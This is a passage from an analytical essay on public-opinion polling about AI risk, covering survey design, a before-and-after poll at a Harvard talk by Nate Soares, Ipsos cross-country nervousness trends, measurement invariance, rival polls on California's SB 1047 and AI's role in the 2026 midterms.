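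The event must also come as a surprise, and nothing else that affects worry can happen at the same time. In September 2026 the resignation, the essay and the reports about rogue agents came so close together that the design could only have measured their combined effect. The event must not change who responds either, because if frightened people become more willing to answer questions about AI, measured worry rises without anyone changing their mind.

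Researchers can test some of this by splitting the sample at an earlier date when nothing happened and checking that the difference is close to zero, or by looking at a question that the event shouldn't affect, such as worry about asteroids. They can also weight the early and late groups to match on age, education and party.

Randomising interview dates is better. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer 2026 survey into two parts, called replicates, and interviewed 652 people from 16 to 28 June and another 668 from 7 to 19 July. If people were assigned to the parts at random, as is normal for replicates, keen and reluctant members are equally common in both, and an event in the first week of July would fall between two comparable groups.

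Samples this small can detect only large effects. The margins of error for the two parts are 4.97 and 4.88 points, so the margin on the difference is √(4.97² + 4.88²), or 7 points. To detect a 3-point difference with the same design effect, Annenberg would have needed about 3,600 people in each part.

Detecting a change in opinion takes fewer interviews if the same people are interviewed twice. Annenberg had also interviewed 1,241 of its summer respondents in February or March. Two separate samples of that size would measure a change with a margin of error of about 5.1 points. When the same people answer both times, much of the random difference between samples disappears, because someone who was worried in March usually still is in June. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, the margin falls to 5.1 × √(1 − 0.7), or 2.8 points. A third interview some months later would show whether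 any effect had lasted. The subtraction above can't show this because it measures only the first few days.

### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

One study did question the same people just before and just after they heard the argument that AI could cause extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

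Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them could be matched across both surveys.

| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
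|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All matched | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average answer, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median went from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but a median of banded answers can only move in whole bands, which can make a small shift look like 20 points.

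The shift is very unlikely to be due to chance. Twenty-nine people moved up and six moved down, and Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times as likely at the observed rate as it would be if both directions were equally common. Politeness is a better explanation, because people who have just spent an hour with a speaker know which answer he hopes for, even in an anonymous poll. To explain the whole shift, politeness would have to account for 23 of the 29 upward moves, or about a quarter of the matched audience. That seems like a lot, but the study had no comparison group, so politeness can't be ruled out.

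The finding that newcomers moved most is less reliable because the organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just learned a lot might well have concluded that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would produce the same pattern even if actual familiarity made no difference.

The larger problem for measuring public opinion is that the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the 2023 statement on making extinction risk a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Nearly half already knew a great deal about the argument or called themselves experts, and only one person had never heard of it. Most people reached by a national news event get a headline and perhaps a minute of television,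 so an hour of discussion with a volunteer audience is a poor guide to how they respond.

The second survey also took place at the event. Without a follow-up weeks or months later, the study can't show how much of the 6-point shift lasted.

### When pollsters ask only after bad news

Pollsters and their clients become interested in AI risk when it is in the news. YouGov wrote its first extinction question within two weeks of the pause letter and ran a second poll days later. Rethink Priorities ran its own poll on 14 April, partly to replicate YouGov's. Quinnipiac University Poll opened its September 2026 release by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise began with a series of warnings "this week".

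This creates a bias when someone compiles the polls into one trend. If alarming news raises worry for a while, the average of the published results is:

average published worry = worry in ordinary weeks + temporary rise × share of polls taken in alarming weeks

Average worry about AI can rise across polls just because more of the polls are taken after scares. Suppose 40% of people are always worried in ordinary weeks and 50% in the weeks after a scare. If one poll in ten is taken after a scare, the average is 41%. If interest in AI then grows, and six polls in ten are taken after a scare, the average is 46%. Measured worry has risen 5 points, although the public reacts to news as it did before and is just as calm in between. Adding more polls doesn't fix this, because the extra polls tend to come in the same weeks.

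Polls prompted by news also tend to ask about that news. A new question about rogue agents, for example, has no earlier results to compare with because the subject barely existed a year before. Its result is easy to mistake for the latest point in an older series. Someone could compare YouGov's 46% from April 2023 with Quinnipiac's 73% from September 2026 and report a 27-point rise in fear of extinction, when much of the gap comes from differences in question wording.

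The bias can also hide a rise if the alarming weeks come at the start of a series. This may have happened with YouGov's extinction question. If ordinary worry in spring 2023 was 40%, and the pause letter briefly raised it to the recorded 46%, then the 45% of April 2026 would be a 5-point rise, not a 1-point fall. Surveys on a regular schedule are less prone to this bias. Pew asks about concern and excitement roughly once a year regardless of the news, and none of its six surveys began within a week of any of the five events.

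## Have other countries followed the same course?

Worry about AI also rose outside the United States in 2023. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous went up in all 25 countries that the polling firm Ipsos surveyed in both late 2021 and mid-2023. The average rise was 11 percentage points, the same as in the US. Ipsos' international average has barely changed since.

Outside the US, few other pollsters have asked the same question about AI more than once, and most of their series end too early or include too few surveys to confirm this pattern.

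### Nervousness rose in every country by mid-2023

Between two Ipsos surveys, the average share of people who agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous" rose from 39% to 52%. Ipsos gives the increase as 12 points in one place and 13 in another. *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers 19,504 people in 28 countries, surveyed in November and December 2021. *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) covers 22,816 people in 31 countries, surveyed between 26 May and 9 June 2023.

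Some of that rise came from a change in which countries were surveyed. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out, and six countries joined, including New Zealand and Ireland, where more than 60% were nervous. In the 25 countries surveyed both times, the average share who were nervous rose about 11 points, from 39.6% to 51%. The table shows twelve of these countries, along with the change in the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

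| Country | Nervous, 2021 | Nervous, 2023 | Change in points | Change in "more benefits than drawbacks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 26% | 50% | +24 | +5 |
| France | 32% | 52% | +20 | +6 |
| Australia | 51% | 69% | +18 | +3 |
| Britain | 50% | 65% | +15 | +8 |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | +14 | +6 |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | +12 | +4 |
| United States | 52% | 63% | +11 | +2 |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | +9 | +5 |
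| India | 53% | 58% | +5 | −6 |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | +3 | +10 |
| Spain | 48% | 51% | +3 | −3 |
| South Africa | 52% | 53% | +1 | +2 |

The samples averaged about 700 people per country, so a rise of 6 points or less in any one country could be due to chance. Nineteen of the 25 rises were larger than that. Thirteen countries had a bigger rise than the United States.

The question seems to have changed between the two surveys. In 2021, before asking it, Ipsos told people that AI meant "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". The 2023 report prints the question without this definition. Ipsos also added a statement about being excited by AI, which may have affected how people answered the one about being nervous. These changes applied in every country, so they could have produced a rise everywhere without any change in opinion.

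The new survey format probably doesn't explain most of the increase. If it had made people more negative about AI, fewer should have said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks, but on average slightly more did. It would also be odd for the same change to add 24 points in Italy and 1 in South Africa.

The last column of the table also shows that nervousness can rise without views of AI becoming more negative overall. In Britain, nervousness rose by 15 points while the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose by 8. The British government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, found that the public liked the idea of AI detecting cancer but not of AI marking homework, and suggested that such differences between uses may explain why unease and approval coexist.

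### Little change since 2023, except in excitement

The AI Index, a yearly report from an institute at Stanford University, compiles Ipsos' later results. Its chapter on opinion, Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), gives the average share who were nervous as 50% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Ipsos' *The British reserve* gives 50% for 2026. The list of countries changed again over these years, but the average shows no sign of a trend.

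Stanford HAI summarised the 2025 results as showing that both optimism and anxiety were rising. The evidence for rising optimism is stronger. The average share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2021 to 54% in 2023, 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Anxiety had only returned to its 2023 level, and it fell back the following year.

The average can stay flat even when opinion in single countries changes a lot. In India, nervousness about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed. Ipsos' Indian respondents are more urban and educated than the population, so that figure may be a poor measure of the change among most Indians.

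Britain has changed in a different way. The share of Britons who said AI products excited them fell from 42% in 2023 to 29% in 2026, while the share who were nervous went from 65% to 62%, a difference that could be chance. The international average for excitement barely changed, from 54% in 2023 to 53% in 2025.

Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, while Pew asks Americans to weigh concern against excitement. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, from an earlier AI Index, put Ipsos' rise to 52% beside Pew's rise to 52%. The matching figures are a coincidence, because someone who is both nervous and excited can agree with both of Ipsos' statements but would probably choose "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's survey. If Pew had asked its question in Britain, the fall in excitement would probably have appeared as growing concern, even though Britons were no more nervous than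 before.

Workers have not become more afraid for their own jobs on average either. In 2023, 36% of workers across the countries Ipsos surveyed expected AI to replace their current job. In 2024 and 2025, 36% or 37% thought this was very or somewhat likely within five years.

### Other repeated questions

The World Risk Poll covers many more countries than Ipsos does. Gallup conducts it for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. In 2019 and 2021, Gallup asked respondents whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. The 2019 question described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions".

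According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, 11% of people in East Asia expected AI to do mostly harm in 2019, compared with 43% in Europe, 47% in North America and 49% in Latin America and the Caribbean. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) gives 13% for East Asia two years later, a rise too small to mean much. Across all 121 countries and territories in 2021, 39% expected mostly help and 28% mostly harm, while 30% had no opinion or didn't know. Both surveys came before ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the 2023 jump happened outside the countries Ipsos surveyed.

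The closest thing to a trend in Europe is a 4-point rise in agreement that AI requires careful management. This comes from comparing the 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, with GovAI's 2023 survey. The change in wording could explain the whole rise, and the surveys are too far apart to show when any real change happened.

The best British evidence besides Ipsos' comes from YouGov, which asked people to choose from lists of possible causes of human extinction. The share choosing AI has risen 12 points since 2016, with 10 of those points coming between February 2022 and 2023. That is much the same period as the American jump, and the question doesn't depend on what people understand by "nervous".

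Other British polls are weak evidence of a trend because different pollsters asked different questions. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024) reported that Britons were more likely than not to think AI would make things better for them personally and for society. In April 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed the public for King's College London's *AI and the future of work* and found more negative views than positive ones. Opinion may well have worsened in between, but Dreksler and colleagues cite two British surveys from 2023 alone that differ almost as much. In August, 25% expected AI's impact to be negative on balance, and in October, 48% thought its risks outweighed its benefits.

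Anxiety about technology may also be growing in Britain. Ipsos (2026) described September's level as a record, but the survey was about technology in general, not just AI.

### Why one country's percentage can't be set beside another's

Most international rankings compare levels of worry rather than changes in it, although levels depend more than changes do on the wording of the questions, the sample and how people tend to answer surveys.

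Even within one language, the choice of word matters. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 41% of respondents in the King's College London survey were afraid of AI, while 62% told Ipsos in the same year that AI products made them nervous. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects. A translator can easily choose an equivalent for "nervous" that differs from it in strength as much as "afraid" does. The Italian word *nervoso* can mean irritable as well as anxious, and the French *concerné* usually means affected rather than worried.

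In Ipsos' 2023 survey, the six most nervous of the 31 countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Ireland, all of them mainly English-speaking. English speakers may really be more worried, since YouGov, using different questions, also found them more negative about AI than western Europeans. But "nervous" may also be a milder word than its translations, and therefore easier to agree with.

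Translation could have affected the trend as well. In 2021, 48% of respondents in Spain were nervous about AI, compared with 32% in France and 26% in Italy, but by 2023 all three figures were between 50% and 52%. If Ipsos revised the French and Italian wording between those surveys, that might explain the convergence. The rise in Italy may have a simpler explanation. The country's data protection regulator blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, which put the risks of AI in the news there weeks before the survey.

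Online samples are a bigger problem in poorer countries. Ipsos warns that its samples in 14 of the 31 countries were more urban, more educated or richer than the general population. These include India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which are also among the countries where it finds the most optimism.

The World Risk Poll and Ipsos got almost opposite results in 2021. In the World Risk Poll, people in southern Asia and southern Africa were more likely to expect AI to harm people in their country than to help them. In the Ipsos survey, 71% of Indian respondents and 57% of South African respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. The two surveys asked different questions, which may account for some of the contrast. Ipsos also surveyed people online, so it could not have reached most Indians. Only 31% of people in southern Asia had used the internet in the past month,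 and worldwide the share was 38% among people with no more than primary education and 94% among those who had studied beyond secondary school.

This can distort trends as well as levels. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of people using the internet rose from 31% to 41% in lower-middle-income countries. As poorer people come online, a survey begins to include respondents it used to miss. If they are more worried about AI than those already online, measured worry rises even if no one changes their mind.

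Unrepresentative sampling doesn't seem to have caused the 2023 rise in nervousness, though. Among the countries that took part both times, nervousness rose by an average of 9 points in the nine with unrepresentative samples and almost 13 points in the 16 with more representative ones.

People in some countries are also more likely than people in others to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. In 2021 Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with eight statements about AI, seven of them broadly positive or neutral and one about being nervous. Agreement was above the international average on all eight in India and below it on all eight in Japan.

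A rough way to allow for this is to compare the answer on nervousness with the same country's average on the other seven statements.

| Country, 2021 | Nervous | Average agreement with the other seven | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 53% | 70% | −17 |
| Japan | 20% | 41% | −21 |
| United States | 52% | 42% | +10 |

India appears 33 points more nervous than Japan, but this adjustment reduces the gap to 4 points. The method is crude, because some Japanese respondents who disagreed that they understood AI may have been answering truthfully rather than out of habit. Still, it suggests that a habit of agreeing can't explain American nervousness, because Americans agreed less than average with all seven other statements and more than average with the one about nervousness.

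People in some countries are also more likely to choose the ends of a scale. Ipsos' published figures combine "very" and "somewhat", which removes most of that problem, but it still affects any comparison of the share of people in each country who are "very worried".

### Measurement invariance

Researchers call a question invariant when the same answer reflects the same attitude in every group that answers it. Measurement invariance can be written as a condition on a simple equation for each country:

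share who say they are nervous = baseline + sensitivity × true attitude

A survey question's baseline includes everything that raises or lowers answers regardless of what people think about AI, such as a translation with milder wording or a habit of agreeing. Its sensitivity is how much answers change when attitudes change. The level of an attitude can be compared between two countries only if the question has the same baseline and sensitivity in both.

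Suppose people in two countries have the same attitude to AI, 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the sensitivity in both is 0.5. If the baseline is 10 in one and 30 in the other, the published shares will be 30% and 50%. The second country would look much more nervous, although its people feel the same.

Changes are easier to compare than levels because a constant baseline cancels out, as does the constant effect of a slanted question. If the attitude in both countries rises from 40 to 60, both shares rise by 10 points. But differences in sensitivity don't cancel out, and if the second country's sensitivity were 1, the same change in attitude would raise its share by 20 points. So Ipsos' results are good evidence that nervousness rose in both Italy and the United States, but they don't prove that Italians' feelings changed twice as much as Americans' did.

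Testing for invariance requires several questions about the same attitude. Researchers fit the equation to each question in each country, then check whether the same baselines and sensitivities fit every country. They can't do this with a single question, because they can't separate its baseline from the country's real attitude. Psychologists have run such tests on longer questionnaires about attitudes to AI, but a good result would not apply to the single questions that Ipsos, Gallup and Pew repeat.

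Ipsos' data suggest that "nervous" may measure something different from one country to another. If nervousness and excitement were opposite ends of one attitude, the most excited countries should be the least nervous. Across the 31 countries in 2023, the correlation between the two was only −0.23, where −1 would be a perfect opposition and 0 no relation. Without the six English-speaking countries at the top of the list, it was 0.18. In Thailand, 80% were excited and 57% were nervous, while in Japan the figures were 51% and 23%.

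Little research could settle whether other countries have followed the same course. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI and found that about 10% compared several countries, while 28% covered the United States. They also note that researchers often use words such as "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, though each means something different.

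These problems also apply to Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries. A single survey can't show that concern is growing, although Tangermann, in *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World*, took this one to mean that much of the world was "growing deeply concerned" about AI. Pew's results on trust are somewhat safer to use, because they compare answers given by the same people. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A habit of giving favourable answers would raise all three figures, so it would not explain their order.

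### What the shared rise says about its cause

The jump in concern in the United States also appears in other countries, as far as surveys 18 months apart can show. Purely American explanations, whether based on the country's politics, job market or media, are therefore unlikely. The rise abroad also fits the pattern within the United States, where concern rose about equally among Democrats and Republicans.

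Whatever caused the rises must have reached most of the 25 countries by early June 2023, as chatbots and the warnings about them had. English-language news can't have been essential, because the two largest rises were in Italy and France. Growing familiarity with AI products doesn't seem to have been the reason either, since the average share of people who said they knew which products used AI rose by only 1 percentage point.

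Average nervousness was still between 50% and 52% in each of the three years after the 2023 survey, which weakens the case that the rise was a brief scare. Ipsos was interviewing people for that survey when the statement on extinction came out on 30 May, so the 2023 figure may have been unusually high. The warnings may have started the rise, but something else has to explain why it lasted.

Ipsos' series can't separate the effect of using chatbots from the effect of hearing about their dangers. Data from a country where people heard the warnings but couldn't easily use ChatGPT would have helped. OpenAI didn't offer it in China or Russia, but neither country was in Ipsos' 2023 report. Both had been in the 2021 survey, when 30% of respondents in China and 28% in Russia were nervous.

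## Does stated worry show what people want governments to do?

Large majorities of Americans support rules on AI when pollsters ask, but almost nobody names AI as the country's most important problem. Stated worry is therefore a fair guide to the direction people want policy to take, but a poor one to which law they want or what they would give up for it.

### Nearly everyone supports safety rules

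In September 2026, 91% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 74% called it very important. "Guardrails" is a vague, appealing word, and the question mentioned no drawbacks, so respondents had little reason to say no.

In another question, which did mention a drawback, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were against. This support is less impressive because most respondents wanted slower development anyway. When the pollsters offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. The question on standards therefore offered those 77% two things they wanted, rather than a trade-off.

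Worry about extinction and support for rules also don't always go together. Since 73% of adults were concerned about a threat to human survival and 91% wanted guardrails, at least 18% wanted guardrails without being concerned about survival. They may have been thinking of fraud, privacy or jobs. And since 38% were very concerned about survival but only 30% wanted to stop development, at least 8% were very concerned and didn't want to stop it.

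Support for regulation can also grow when worry doesn't. In one survey cited by Dreksler and colleagues, support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% in the United States between 2020 and 2022, and from 66% to 80% in Britain. General concern in Pew's surveys barely changed between 2021 and 2022, then jumped in 2023.

People are much less sure who should write the rules. In 2023, 63% of Americans thought government regulators didn't understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. American voters who read arguments for both national and international regulation in July 2023 preferred international regulation by 41% to 24%, and about a third chose neither.

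Worry about jobs seems to go with support for some policies but not others. Dreksler and colleagues describe a study of 24 mostly rich countries by Busemeyer and Tober (2023), which found that people worried about automation were more likely to support compensation for workers, such as longer unemployment benefits, but not more likely to support spending on education and retraining. Training courses may therefore not be what people worried about job losses want from their government.

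Expecting job losses doesn't make people want to ban the technology either. The Argument's *NEW POLL* (2026) reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. The same voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused widespread harm, but Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that a basic income could mean $15,000 a year or $50,000. Voters who support a basic income may therefore want different policies.

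### Almost nobody puts AI first

Gallup (2026) asks an open question about the country's most important problem and sorts the answers into categories, none of which is specifically for AI. The closest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April 2026. In every other month from January to July it was below 0.5%, which is fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration.

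Some answers about AI may be in other categories. A fear of losing work to AI could fall under unemployment, and an unusual answer could fall under "other non-economic" problems. Those two categories totaled 5% in July, so even if every answer in them was about AI, AI is unlikely to have been much more common than that.

There is no sign of an increase during the year. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, the technology category was still at no more than 1% in September, the month of the warnings about rogue agents, though some interviews took place before them.

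Polls that give people a list of issues leave a different impression. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. This is compatible with Gallup's flat result, because a list reminds people that AI is a possible answer, and an issue can climb from very low to fairly low without becoming the first one people think of. The Argument's poll, in which 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, is also consistent with this explanation.

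Congressional staff seem to have judged the public's priorities about right. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior staff in April and found that 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. The share choosing AI or data centres was similar among Democratic (7%) and Republican (5%) staff.

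### Do people have a settled view to report?

Political scientists have long suspected that many survey answers don't reflect an opinion the person held before being asked. Philip Converse made the classic case in the 1960s, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. If they had been changing their minds gradually, their 1956 answers should have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 ones, but both matches were about equally weak. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions and that most of the others were answering more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

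John Zaller proposed a less pessimistic version in 1992, in which most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer with whichever one the question or the news has just brought to mind. For example, someone who believes both that AI is dangerous and that politicians ruin industries would support a law on AI if asked about danger and oppose it if asked about politicians. These answers aren't random, but they don't reflect a settled view of the law either.

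Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro replied to Converse, in *The Rational Public* (1992), that the public as a whole can have a stable and sensible opinion even if many of its members don't. Random answers in one direction cancel random answers in the other:

published support = (1 − u) × support among people with settled views + u × support among people answering on the spot

Suppose 40% of respondents have no settled view on a policy and answer on the spot, in effect by tossing a coin, while 70% of the rest support it. Published support is then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%. If the pollster interviews the same 1,000 people again, about 200 of the 400 coin-tossers will change their answers, but the total will still be about 62%. If support among people with settled views rises by 10 points, the total rises by 6, so the published trend is in the right direction but too small.

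People's errors cancel out only if they are independent, and everyone in a poll reads the same question. If the wording leads 90% of the people without settled views to support the policy, total support is 78%. If it leads only 10% of them to support it, the total is 46%. Interviewing more people doesn't help, because the same wording influences them too.

AI polls give some support to each side. Pew's plateau of 50% to 52% isn't evidence of settled opinion, because a large enough group of people answering by coin toss would also produce about 50% every time. Differences between groups are better evidence. Random answers wouldn't differ by age or party, but Pew and Gallup separately found pessimism growing among young adults, and Democrats and Republicans switched places after the presidency changed hands. A good part of general concern must therefore come from something people already think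 or feel about AI.

Support for broad restraint also persists under modest changes in wording, as when YouGov varied its question on a pause. But on particular bills, the wording can change which side has the majority.

### Rival polls on one California bill

In 2024 California's legislature debated Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies developing the most advanced AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. Both sides published polls. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found in July that 59% of California voters supported the bill and 20% opposed it. In August, a poll for the Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% of likely voters in favor and 46% against.

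The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers who had not taken "appropriate precautions" liable if their models caused catastrophic harm. It gave supporters' warning that AI could help with cyber attacks and biological weapons, and then critics' worry that such laws would hit small and open-source developers hardest. Respondents to the Chamber's poll read, just before they answered, that "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" could make companies leave the state or the country, "taking investment and jobs away from California".

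According to The American Prospect, Wiener called the Chamber's version "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a bill no one was proposing. A push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey.

After criticism of its earlier polls, the AI Policy Institute ran another with wording agreed between its director, Daniel Colson, and Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten were in favour of the bill.

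| | AI Policy Institute, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | Wording agreed with Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question mentioned | Safety tests, liability, cyber attacks, biological weapons, burden on small developers | "Burdensome regulations", companies leaving, lost investment and jobs | Arguments from supporters and opponents |
| Support | 59% | 28% | More than 60% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | About 25% |
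| Support among people who took a side | 75% | 38% | About 71% |

If the two rival polls sampled comparable voters, at most 28% would have supported the bill under both wordings, and at most 20% would have opposed it under both. More than half would not have consistently supported or opposed it. This calculation is rough because one poll covered all voters and the other only likely voters, but sampling error can't explain the 31-point difference in support.

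Voters with quite firm views could still have given different answers, so this result is weaker evidence for the theory of non-attitudes than it looks. Someone who wants safety tests and doesn't want to lose jobs would support the bill as the institute described it and oppose it as the Chamber described it. That voter lacked a view on whether SB 1047 would drive companies away, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

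Of the three questions, the jointly written one measures opinion best, because someone on each side had a reason to object to loaded phrases. Its result was close to the institute's own, so the institute's July wording doesn't seem to have inflated support by much. But the joint question measured what voters thought after reading a short summary, and in an actual campaign most voters would have read something longer and more slanted.

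Supporters of the bill interpreted their polls favourably. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), from an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called the 59% "broad and overwhelming support". When the AI company Anthropic proposed changes to the bill, the AI Policy Institute released a poll showing 65% support and presented it as evidence that Californians rejected a weaker version. But opposition had also grown, from 20% in July to 25%. Among people who took a side, support had fallen from 75% to 72%, so the apparent gain came from fewer people being undecided.

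Opponents shaped the answers differently, by making claims that the bill's text didn't support. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists several, including claims about which developers the bill covered. If voters have already heard a false description, even a balanced question will measure their opinion of that description rather than of the actual bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, despite the majorities in favour.

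A similar contest began in 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported a survey by the polling firm Echelon Insights in which Americans across the political spectrum strongly opposed the ban. Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, called the ban "reckless" in the same release. A matching poll from the ban's supporters is harder to find, but they could have cited the Chamber's 2024 survey, in which 51% of likely California voters thought AI policy was best handled at the federal level, 25% at the state level, and 24% weren't sure.

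People can prefer a federal law and still want states to be able to pass their own until there is one. Each side could therefore have quoted real answers from the poll, one to claim that voters wanted the federal government in charge and the other to claim that they wanted states free to act. The Senate removed the ban on state laws by 99 votes to 1, but that doesn't show that the poll persuaded anyone.

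### Did AI move votes in November 2026?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, and AI seems to have decided few votes for candidates. Before the election, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said the economy was the country's most important issue, and about three in ten said the state of democracy.

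Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI itself was "literally the bottom option at one percent" of what drove people's votes (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Industry lobbyists and campaigners for regulation could therefore both cite Cygnal's polling of the same electorate.

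The 1% probably understates AI's part in the result. A voter who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill could reasonably have chosen the cost of living as the main issue. People are also not very good at knowing why they voted as they did.

Direct votes on data centres went very differently. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped get them built. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

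Polls had pointed to this result. In May, Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their local area, with 48% of all adults strongly opposed. With national opposition that high, a local majority against building would be normal even if opinion varied a lot between places. The 41 places weren't typical, since such measures usually reach the ballot where somebody has already organised opposition. Still, this is the clearest case of votes matching what people told pollsters about AI.

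It also shows why a low ranking doesn't prove that people don't care. Someone choosing a senator has to weigh AI against the economy, healthcare and other issues, which usually matter more to them. A ballot measure on data centres doesn't require that trade-off, so even an opinion on an issue that ranks 29th can decide how someone votes.

It is unclear how much these votes had to do with AI risk. People complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, some participants called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the buildings would be used for surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford University, argued that wider anxieties about AI had influenced how people saw the buildings, and noted that Democratic and Republican areas voted much the same way. People could have any of these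 concerns without fearing extinction, and they might have opposed a warehouse that used as much power almost as strongly.

Campaigns behaved as if the subject would win votes. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which cited an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Campaigns test their messages and pay for private polls, so their spending is some evidence of what they thought voters would respond to. But an advertisement can also be aimed at donors or at supporters who would vote Democratic anyway.

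Journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that political groups favouring fast AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's more cautious view fits the evidence better. The industry-backed network Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, but that was one race in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere. Showing that AI made the difference would require comparing similar districts where it was and wasn't an issue.

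Politicians may act on the result whatever caused it. Hashim reported that some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches, and he expected members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's campaign money. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, noted that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, but said he hadn't seen their private polls.

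### How much weight should public worry carry?

One argument for heeding public worry about AI is that the public bears the risk. Dreksler and colleagues argue that the public will use these systems, feel their effects and elect the people in charge of governing them, so rules that ignore what people think may lose legitimacy and work less well. The public's view is also fairly clear on the broadest questions. Majorities in both parties worry about AI, and people express a desire for safety rules in many surveys with different wording. Most people would, at least at first, support a government that required independent testing of powerful models.

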